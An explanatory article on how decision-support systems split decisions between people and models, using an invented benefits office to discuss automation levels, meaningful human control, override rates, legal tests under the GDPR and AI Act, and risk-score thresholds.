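# How decision-support systems divide decisions between humans and models

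## The steps of a decision and five ways to divide them

A decision-support system is software that performs some of the steps of a decision that a person or an office is responsible for. Banks use these systems to check loan applicants' credit, railways to find worn track, and hospitals to identify patients whose condition may soon get worse. The field grew out of research around 1960 on how organisations make decisions, and became a subject of its own in the 1970s. Many of today's systems are built around a model, which is a program, usually fitted to past cases, that takes in information about a case and returns a number, a proposed action or text.

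Decision-support systems differ widely in how much of a decision the model takes over. One program displays a risk figure beside a patient's name and leaves the rest to the doctor, while another rejects a benefits claim and sends the letter. Comparing such systems requires breaking the decision into steps.

### Seven steps and an invented office

Someone has to gather the evidence, select what matters in it, estimate how likely the facts in question are, weigh the consequences of a mistake, choose an action and carry it out, and someone may then review the result. These seven steps are useful for recording whether a person or a model did each part of a decision, but they are a poor description of how people think. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes one account of clinical reasoning in which doctors form a few hypotheses early and then look for evidence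 to confirm or exclude them, and another in which experts recognise a familiar pattern and try out one plan at a time. The steps still get done, though out of order and partly at once.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month, 100 of them from people who are not eligible. The office can wrongly refuse an eligible person or wrongly pay an ineligible one, and it regards a wrong refusal as four times as bad. If a wrong payment counts as one unit of harm, paying every claim unread causes 100 units of harm a month, and refusing every claim causes 3,600. Paying every claim is also the right decision in 90% of cases, so a model with 90% accuracy may be of no use to this office.

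One of the 1,000 invented claims comes from a part-time cleaner. Her bank statement shows a large deposit that her form does not mention. On page 31 of her 40-page file, her sister explains in a letter that the money repaid a loan.

### Five designs

| Design | Steps the model performs | Steps that stay with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Estimates | Reading the file, weighing, choosing, carrying out, reviewing |
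| Recommending | Estimates, applies a threshold, proposes an action | Setting the threshold in advance, accepting or rejecting the proposal, carrying out, reviewing |
| Deciding | Estimates, applies a threshold, chooses, carries out | Setting the threshold in advance, handling any claims the model passes on, reviewing |
| Summarising | Selects the evidence | Estimating, weighing, choosing, carrying out, reviewing |
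| Auditing (of people's decisions) | Reviews | Everything up to the decision, and the response to whatever the model flags |

With a scoring system, the caseworker opens the cleaner's file and sees 0.85 beside the cleaner's name. This score is the model's estimate of the probability that the claim is ineligible. The system doesn't recommend or take any action based on it. The caseworker still reads the file, and may well find the sister's letter.

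Scores are easiest to use when they are calibrated, which means that they match frequencies. Of all the claims that a calibrated model scores at 0.7, about 70% turn out to be ineligible. Checking calibration takes many claims whose true status is known, because any single claim that scores 0.7 and proves eligible may belong to the expected 30%. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. A model that gave every claim in the office a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated, because 100 claims in 1,000 are ineligible, but it would not help caseworkers find the ineligible ones.

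Research on decision support often uses "calibration" in a different sense. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, a review of 24 recent works by Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), the word mostly refers to whether people's trust in a system, or their confidence in themselves, matches how often the system or the person is right. Trust can be well calibrated even when the model is not, for example when a caseworker has learned to ignore a badly calibrated model.

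A recommending system turns the 0.85 into advice. The caseworker sees the word "refuse" and buttons to accept or reject the advice. The advice depends on a threshold, the score above which the system recommends a given action. Suppose the office has set the threshold for refusal at 0.8. It has to be high because a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong payment. The office weighed those consequences when it set the threshold, once for all claims, before the cleaner applied. If a new manager lowers the threshold to 0.6, the model and its scores stay the same, but caseworkers see more recommendations to refuse.

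A threshold also depends on calibration. The office expects about 15 of every 100 people it refuses at a score of 0.85 to be eligible. If only 60% of the claims with that score are ineligible, the number is 40, but the caseworker's screen looks the same either way.

A deciding system sends the cleaner her refusal letter without involving a caseworker. Staff learn of her case if she complains or if they look for it. Few offices would need to hand over every decision at once. Under selective automation, the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to people. For example, it might pay every claim with a score below 0.05 and leave the rest, including the cleaner's, to caseworkers.

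A summarising system shows the caseworker a case summary, a shorter text that the model writes to stand in for the 40 pages of evidence in the file. It gives no figure or advice. The summary's eight lines cover the cleaner's hours, her wages and the undeclared deposit, and may or may not mention the letter on page 31.

In an audit, a model reviews a caseworker's decision after it is made, or a caseworker reviews a model's. If a caseworker has refused the cleaner, an auditing model might send the file back with a note that the refusal does not address the sister's letter. If a model has refused her, a caseworker might pull her file in a monthly sample of the model's refusals. The staff see a list of decisions to look at again.

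All five designs let the office keep formal authority, which is the right to make or overturn a decision. But they differ a good deal in effective control, which is how much the outcome depends on a person's own judgement of the case.

### Levels of automation

Written schemes for dividing work between people and machines come from aviation. Fitts (1951), in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report for the American Air Navigation Development Board, listed what people do better and what machines do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, count eleven statements in the list and date the study of "function allocation" from it. A Financial Times column, which ran in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, still begins its history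 of the problem with Fitts.

A list of this kind encourages designers to assign each task to either the person or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes this as the traditional approach, and intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep human operators involved. The best-known set of levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of people who remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No machine of the time could do that job unaided, but partial automation was expected to bring some of the benefits of full automation sooner.

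Later writers condensed the scheme into a list of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the human. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what it tells the human afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the human. The invented office's recommending system is at level 4 or 5, and its deciding system is at 7 or above.

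Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the scheme more flexible by separating four kinds of work (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and letting the level of automation differ between them. In these terms, the scoring system has much automation in the analysis and hardly any in the decision. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

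Much talk about AI still uses the single scale from manual to automatic, which ranks summaries too low. A summary proposes no alternatives and takes no action, so it falls near the bottom of the list of ten, beside a computer that offers no help. Yet if the eight-line summary of the cleaner's case omits her sister's letter, and the caseworker reads only the summary, the refusal is nearly settled before the caseworker begins. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point about options. If a machine can filter the options it fetches, and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear which of them holds the power, even though fetching options seems a lesser job than choosing among them.

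The scale describes audits less well. Suppose caseworkers decide all 1,000 claims, and a model then checks every decision and sends 50 back. This is level 1 because humans made every decision, even though 50 outcomes may change because of the model. If the model instead decides all 1,000 claims and caseworkers check a sample, the system is at level 7 or higher, whether the sample contains two files or five hundred. The top levels distinguish a computer that reports what it did from one that doesn't, but someone still has to use that report to check the decisions, and the scale doesn't cover that work.

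Sheridan and Verplank claimed much less for their levels than later users have. Their original table ran to three pages and listed the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them. As Johnson and colleagues point out, its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Deciding a benefits claim takes several such steps. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels.

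The version of levels with four kinds of work can account for summaries by scoring them high on analysis and low on decision. Johnson and colleagues object that sorting the work into kinds still ignores how the parts depend on one another. The cleaner's case supports this objection, because a "manual" decision made from an automated summary is manual only in a limited sense. The four kinds of work also end with the action, so they leave out audits. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eight dimensions for clinical systems, among them who takes part, who controls what, and the timing of each contribution. A list of steps leaves out timing, which matters because a doctor who forms a view before seeing the model's advice is in a different position from one who sees the advice first. But the steps are enough to tell the five designs apart, and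 they are easier to fill in for an actual office than eight dimensions.

### Products that combine designs

Much of the experimental literature concerns a simpler arrangement than most of these. *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023 and sorted the exchanges between people and AI into seven patterns. Most exchanges were simple, and few were what the reviewers would call interactive. The review shows that much of what researchers know about human involvement comes from people accepting or rejecting a suggestion. It cannot show how common the other designs are in practice, because the reviewers searched for "AI-advised" decisions, in which the system recommends and the human makes the final choice.

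Real products are often harder to classify. Sivaraman and colleagues built several interfaces for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and watched 25 physicians think aloud as they used them on difficult cases. In one prototype, the physician picks a treatment plan, and the screen shows the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under that plan, along with how often similar patients received it. The predicted risk is a score, but the frequency is harder to classify. Although the system has recommended nothing, a physician who learns that most colleagues did something else has received something close to advice. Other information in the study included recommendations of a plan and notes on what was unusual about the patient. Some pieces of information helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the case, while others prompted them to consider an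 alternative. These differences are a reason to classify the parts of a product separately, even when they share a screen.

A general-purpose chat assistant has no fixed design. A caseworker in the invented office might paste in the cleaner's file and ask for the main points, which makes the assistant a summarising system. Asking "How likely is it that she's ineligible?" makes it a scoring system, and asking "So should I refuse?" makes it a recommending one. If the assistant has access to the office's software, the caseworker can make the choice and then tell it to send the letter. The next morning, the caseworker can ask it to check the previous day's refusals. Because all of this happens in the same window, an office that approved the assistant for summaries may not notice that it is also being used for the other steps. If the assistant answers the question about likelihood with "70%",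 that looks just like a score from a purpose-built model, but nobody can tell whether it is calibrated until someone collects many such answers and compares them with whether the claimants were in fact ineligible.

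## What human control means and how to tell whether it exists

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office buys the recommending system and assigns one caseworker to accept or reject its advice. Her job description gives her formal authority over every claim, but her effective control depends on whether she can form her own judgement of a claim and on what happens when it differs from the model's.

People can have authority over a decision without much control over it, and the reverse. A caseworker who clicks "accept" on a model's recommendations 1,000 times a month has authority but hardly any control. An assistant who prepares files for a busy manager may have no authority but a great deal of control, because the manager signs whatever the assistant suggests. A model whose advice the caseworker always accepts has the same kind of control as the assistant.

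### What a reviewer needs

To control the outcome, a caseworker needs access to the evidence, enough time, competence, freedom to disagree without penalty, and the power to change the result.

A caseworker who sees only a case summary may never learn of the sister's letter, and a score alone gives her even less information. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the innovation lab of France's data protection authority, points out that checking a number usually means redoing the inference behind it. To say that 0.85 is too high, the caseworker would have to estimate the probability herself, which is the work the office bought the model to do.

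Reading 1,000 files for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one full-time caseworker. An office that bought the system to save staff time may not want to pay for those hours. Barot reports that deliberating very briefly leads people to follow the system's suggestions closely.

To be competent, reviewers need to know the benefit rules and where the model tends to fail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends training in which reviewers see the system's errors before they have to catch them at work.

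Offices can penalise disagreement without meaning to. If accepting the model's advice takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, a caseworker who has a doubt but can't yet put it into words may let the advice stand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes asking for a documented reason either way and making sure overrides don't count against staff whose targets depend on the number of cases they close.

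A reviewer can lack power even when the screen has a "reject" button. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's input. Power over a case also differs from power over the system. In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), speech transcription works worse for some applicants, so the software that evaluates them may be wrong too. The person handling an application can ignore the software and assess the applicant independently, while staff with a wider view can switch it off. A caseworker who can only correct the cleaner's claim will see the same mistake in the next file because the system hasn't changed.

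Sterz and colleagues list four conditions: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The last is easy to forget. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the evidence, time and power to change any outcome, and use them to overturn good decisions. A recruiter whose job is to find the best candidates may also be a poor choice to check the hiring process for unfairness, because the two duties can conflict.

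### Tracking and tracing

Much of the thinking about human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, people included, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is what the system would have done if the circumstances had been different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies, apparently without mistakes, by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For the benefits office, the question is whether the cleaner's outcome depends on what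 her deposit was. A repaid loan is a reason to pay her claim, and undeclared wages are a reason to refuse it. A system that would refuse her in both cases does not track those reasons.

A caseworker who approves everything the model proposes adds nothing to tracking, because the outcome is the same whatever she would have thought of the file. The system can still meet the tracking condition, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to designers, legislators or policymakers, as long as they are human. If the model took the sister's letter into account as the benefit rules intend, the system could pass even though the caseworker never opened a file and the model was in effect making the decisions.

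It therefore matters whose reasons count, and which ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this letter now, and the distant reasons behind it. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly without serving the distant ones. The office's "accept" button sends the letter every time the caseworker clicks it, whether or not the letter serves the office's aim of paying everyone who is eligible.

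Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The caseworker who approves everything may know that refusals go out in her name but not that the model never reads attached letters. The engineers know the model doesn't read the letters but assume that caseworkers do. Nobody has both pieces of knowledge, so the system fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap. A manager who understood the model and accepted responsibility for its refusals could meet the condition, even without seeing any individual claim.

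A system can meet both conditions without being good, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. Designers also need more specific guidance, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) looks for system properties that would put the two conditions into practice.

### Approving military targets

Ensuring enough time for review is especially hard in military target approval, because speed is often the reason for using the system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites 2024 accounts by Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham of officers who approved a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. The officers used the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the person. Abraham's reporting concerned Israel's war in Gaza and relied on unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli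 military disputed it and said that its analysts examine targets independently. The twenty-second figure comes from testimony about the quickest approvals, so it doesn't establish how long a typical one took.

If the account is right, each officer had formal authority, since each could have withheld approval, but spent twenty seconds on each target. In that time, an officer could check one visible fact and so control whatever depended on it, but could not examine the evidence that the system had chosen the right person or consider who else might be nearby.

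One response is to require more from the person who gives the final approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some critics of autonomous weapons want a human decision close in time to every attack. The twenty-second approvals would satisfy that rule if it meant only that an officer must press the button. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly objects that an operator "in the kill chain" has limited information and little time, and that getting a complete picture would take so long that it would defeat the purpose of the system.

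Another response, from the legal scholar Roorda, is that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control when they plan an operation and choose the weapon, even if nobody approves the individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised long before an attack, but doubt that following current procedures is enough. In their view, a commander would have to understand how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, how vulnerable it is to tampering, how its operators were trained, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

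Anyone defending a twenty-second approval would therefore have to show that somebody had done the longer work beforehand of learning how often the system picked the wrong people and deciding where its use was acceptable. The officers' accounts show that a signature at the end is poor evidence of this work, though they don't establish whether anyone did it.

### Why the override rate misleads

Offices often want to measure whether reviewers actually check the model's outputs. The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A rate of zero suggests that they approve outputs without checking them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found guidance from European and British regulators that treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are in effect automated.

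Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 40 of the 1,000. Each output is either right or wrong, so overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. If 30 of the overrides correct errors, 20 of the model's errors remain and the reviewer adds 10, for a total of 30. If only 10 of the overrides correct errors, 40 of the model's errors remain and the reviewer adds 30, for a total of 70.

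| Reviewer | Overrides | Right overrides | Model's errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mostly overrides wrong outputs | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Mostly overrides right outputs | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Picks 40 outputs at random (on average) | 40 | 2 | 48 | 38 | 86 |

The total number of errors is the model's errors plus the wrong overrides, minus the right ones, so overriding reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. Three of these reviewers have the same 4% override rate, but two of the three make more errors than the reviewer who approves everything. This can also happen in practice. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

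A reviewer can reduce the total number of errors and still increase the harm if some errors are worse than others. The benefits office counts a wrong refusal as four units of harm and a wrong payment as one. If all 50 of the model's errors are wrong payments, they cause 50 units of harm. A reviewer who corrects 30 of them but wrongly refuses 10 eligible people leaves 20 wrong payments and 10 wrong refusals, which cause 60 units of harm even though there are 20 fewer errors.

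A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If a model made only five mistakes in 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer would override 0.5% of the outputs. Setting a target would make the rate even harder to interpret, because caseworkers could reverse a few claims just to meet it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends considering correction rates together with the reasons for each rejection, the time spent and a review of actual cases.

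### Better measures

The office can test directly whether a reviewer notices mistakes by planting errors. It takes old claims whose true status it knows, attaches wrong advice to some of them, mixes them into the caseworker's queue, and removes them before any letter goes out. Some of the planted claims must carry correct advice, since otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. This comes close to a practical test of tracking, because the office can plant two versions of the cleaner's file, one with the sister's letter and one without, and see whether the outcome changes.

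If the caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the model actually makes. A test in the first week may overstate how well the caseworker will catch errors later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends that agencies test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, because reliance that builds up over time can make people miss even obvious errors.

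Another method is to record the caseworker's judgement before she sees the model's output. Suppose she judges 200 claims this way and disagrees with the model on 40 of them. If she then switches to the model's answer in all 40, the model's answer determines the outcome whenever they disagree, and if she never switches, the model has no influence on her decisions. Most reviewers will fall somewhere between, and once the true status of the claims is known, the office can check whether the switches were improvements. The record also distinguishes a caseworker who reads the file and agrees with the model from one who agrees without reading it, which the override rate doesn't.

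However, judging first changes the work being measured, because the caseworker has to read the file, which she might not do on an ordinary day. The results therefore show what she can do more clearly than what she usually does. Barot adds that people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds, which reduces the benefit of good advice. In one arrangement in that review, they don't have to, because the person and the model decide separately and someone else settles the disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from which.

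Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but short times are more informative than long ones. Nobody reads a 40-page file in twenty seconds, so a very short time shows that the caseworker did not use the evidence. A long time may only mean that the file was open while she did something else. Averages can also mislead, since an average of five minutes over 1,000 claims could mean that she approved 900 of them in ten seconds each and studied the other 100 for about 48 minutes each. That might be a sensible way to work if she picked the right 100, which the planted errors would help to show.

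### Legal tests of who decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Barot lists three exceptions, which are the person's consent, necessity for a contract, and explicit legal authorisation. The word "solely" leaves a loophole because an employer or a bank could add a person who just clicks "accept". Regulators tried to close it through guidance. The group of European data protection authorities that interpreted the GDPR called for oversight that was more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner took the view that Article 22 still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps a decision.

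In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. Banks use this score when they decide whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank makes the lending decision. This rested on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court was also concerned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection and risk "circumventing Article 22" (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the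 person invokes it.

The Court treated the score itself as the decision, so it had less need to assess what the bank's employees did. Barot presents the ruling slightly differently, as a finding that the employees' involvement was not meaningful. Under the ruling, a system described as only producing scores can legally count as making decisions. But "almost all cases" is an agreement rate and has the weakness described above. It would be about the same whether the bank's staff studied every application and agreed with an accurate score or read nothing.

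The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also permits more solely automated decisions than the old rule did, with safeguards such as a right to contest them, and keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If a caseworker approves every file unread, that probably doesn't count as meaningful involvement. It is harder to classify the decisions of a caseworker who reads some files for a minute, and the Act sets no minimum review time or error-detection rate.

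Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this concern with how well people can oversee a system with Article 22 of the GDPR, which on its natural reading is about whether a human took part in the decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do: understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

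Together these duties cover competence and power well, but they cover time less fully. An office could buy a system that meets Article 14 and then give its caseworkers twenty seconds per claim. The duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit, employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says that until late 2027, contracts will settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

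### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". All of them were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and Green argues that most of the evidence is against this. People defer to wrong advice and override correct advice, even when they are experts with full authority to disagree. Overseeing an algorithm may also be harder than making the predictions it replaced. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes.

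Green then argues that requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe to adopt, even if a government would otherwise hesitate to let it make decisions. The reviewer catches few of the errors, so the public gets the flawed tool and a false sense of security, and the blame tends to fall on the reviewer. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the tool's errors, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green considers this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if the score can change a sentence, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

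Green would keep human reviewers but stop treating them as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

Sterz and colleagues answer part of Green's criticism. They consider the evidence mixed because operators have caught automated errors in some settings, and their four conditions provide a definition of effective oversight, which Green found missing from the policies. They also describe systems that offer a person a short set of answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. This shows that people and models can do better together, but it is odd evidence for human control because people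 improved when they had fewer options.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but disputes the assumption that reviewers work alone with a machine, arguing that professionals develop judgement by working with colleagues, the developers of their tools and the people their decisions affect. A caseworker who could ask a colleague about the cleaner's deposit, or phone the cleaner, might do better than one who has only a screen. This is plausible, and a test of reviewers working alone would not measure the benefit. An office that relied on such consultation would still need to show that it helps staff catch more errors.

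Green also allows that better designs could help, and mentions asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. So the disagreement about reviewers' abilities is narrower than it looks, and is partly about who has to produce the evidence. Green has the stronger case on that point, because an office can run a planted-error test at modest cost before it buys a system, while a claimant who is wrongly refused cannot find out how many mistakes the reviewer usually catches. The replies are weaker against Green's objection to tools that would be unjust even if they were accurate, such as some police uses of facial recognition, since a very good reviewer would make such a tool easier to defend.

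## Systems that score

A scoring system that shows 0.85 beside the cleaner's name leaves the caseworker to weigh the two possible mistakes and decide whether to pay the claim. Formally, this gives her more control than a recommending system would, but people who never see the claim have already made part of the decision by choosing what the model predicts and how the screen shows it.

### Deriving the threshold

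Let p be the probability that a claim is ineligible, C_refuse the harm of refusing an eligible person, and C_pay the harm of paying an ineligible one. A refusal is a mistake only if the claimant is eligible, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected harm of refusing is (1 − p) × C_refuse. The expected harm of paying is p × C_pay. Refusing does less harm when

(1 − p) × C_refuse < p × C_pay,

which rearranges to

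p > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_pay).

The benefits office counts a wrong refusal as four units of harm and a wrong payment as one, so its threshold for refusing a claim is 4/5, or 0.8. At the cleaner's score of 0.85, the expected harm is 0.6 units from refusing and 0.85 from paying, so the office should refuse. At a score of 0.75, the expected harm would be 1 unit from refusing and 0.75 from paying, so the office should pay.

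The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose a calibrated model scores 20 of the 1,000 claims at 0.95, 20 at 0.85, 30 at 0.7, 20 at 0.55 and 40 at 0.3. The other 870 have very low scores, though 20 of them are ineligible.

| Harm of a wrong refusal, in wrong payments | Threshold | Claims refused | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid | The cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
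| 9 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 81 | Paid |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 64 | Refused |
| 2 | 0.67 | 70 | 13 | 43 | Refused |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 22 | 32 | Refused |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. The office cannot choose between the rows using data about claims alone, so whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgement. This is true even of choosing the most accurate threshold. The last row has the fewest mistakes, 54 in all, but it is the right choice only for an office that thinks the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. By the benefits office's own weights, the last row causes 120 units of harm, compared with 100 from paying every claim unread and 80 from the 0.8 threshold.

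If the caseworker sees only a score, she makes this value judgement herself, and a colleague may make a different one. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is nine times as bad as a wrong payment would pay the cleaner. An official threshold is more consistent and easier for claimants to challenge, but it moves the judgement from the caseworker to the manager.

The derivation also assumes that paying and refusing are the only options. Suppose the caseworker can phone the claimant at a cost of 0.3 units, and the call always settles the question. Phoning is then best for any score between 0.3 and 0.925, including the cleaner's. A caseworker given only a score can still consider phoning, but an office that converts scores directly into payments and refusals has ruled that out.

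### Choosing what to predict

Before a model can produce a score, someone has to decide what the score is a probability of. The benefits office might train its model to predict whether past caseworkers refused a claim, but the model would then learn their habits, including their mistakes. The office might instead train it to predict whether an investigator found the claim ineligible, but then the model could learn only from claims that somebody investigated.

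A score can do a lot of damage if the model predicts the wrong thing, even when the arithmetic is correct. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The model predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who looked only at the score could not have seen the problem.

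In bail decisions, US judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go free before trial and whether that requires a cash deposit. Dozens of US jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags the risk of a violent one. Researchers can observe "new criminal activity" only as an arrest or a citation, so someone who commits a crime and isn't caught counts as a success, and more heavily policed people are more likely to count as failures.

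Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Triage Score*: a risk score covers only what would happen without an intervention. Some defendants would be rearrested only if the judge released them without cash bail, and for them bail prevents a crime. Others would be rearrested either way. A risk score can be equally high for both groups, although bail does nothing useful for the second. Bail may even make some people more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues propose a framework that counts what would happen under each available decision, but they don't build a working score, which would be difficult because nobody observes the same defendant both with and without bail.

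### How a number steers judgement

People tend to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. A risk score deserves far more attention than a random number, but a caseworker who sees a score of 0.85 before she opens the file may read the undeclared deposit as confirmation and stop before page 31.

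Green, whose objections to oversight rules appear above, ran several experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen on how scores affect people. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online workers predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. Workers who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and it raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

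A second paper by Green and Chen, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), more directly examines the part of a decision that a score leaves to people. They asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions about bail and government loans, which require weighing risk against other goals. The scores improved the participants' estimates, but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave out by 8.3%. So a score can influence how people weigh risk against other goals even when the screen includes no guidance on how to do so. Judges and loan officers may respond differently from these lay participants.

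Colours and labels steer people more openly. If the benefits office shows scores above 0.8 in red, 0.8 acts as a threshold for refusal, even though the word "refuse" doesn't appear. A designer may have chosen 0.8 because it is a round number. People can also interpret the same label differently. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports a 2019 finding that judges more often ignored recommendations to release moderate-risk defendants when the defendants were Black. It quotes the law professor Megan Stevenson, who explained that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

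### The case for coarse scores

There is a serious argument for using bands on purpose, even though they can hide a threshold. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) paid 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors ten cents for each correct decision on simplified versions of real loan applications. One group worked without a model, and another saw the model's probability. Three more groups learned only whether the probability was above a cut-off, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

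The group with the 50% cut-off did best. Its decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate than those of the group that saw the full probability and 6 points more accurate than those of the group without a model. It was also about 7% faster than the full-probability group. The other two cut-offs did less well, so the benefit came from the choice of cut-off as well as from simplicity.

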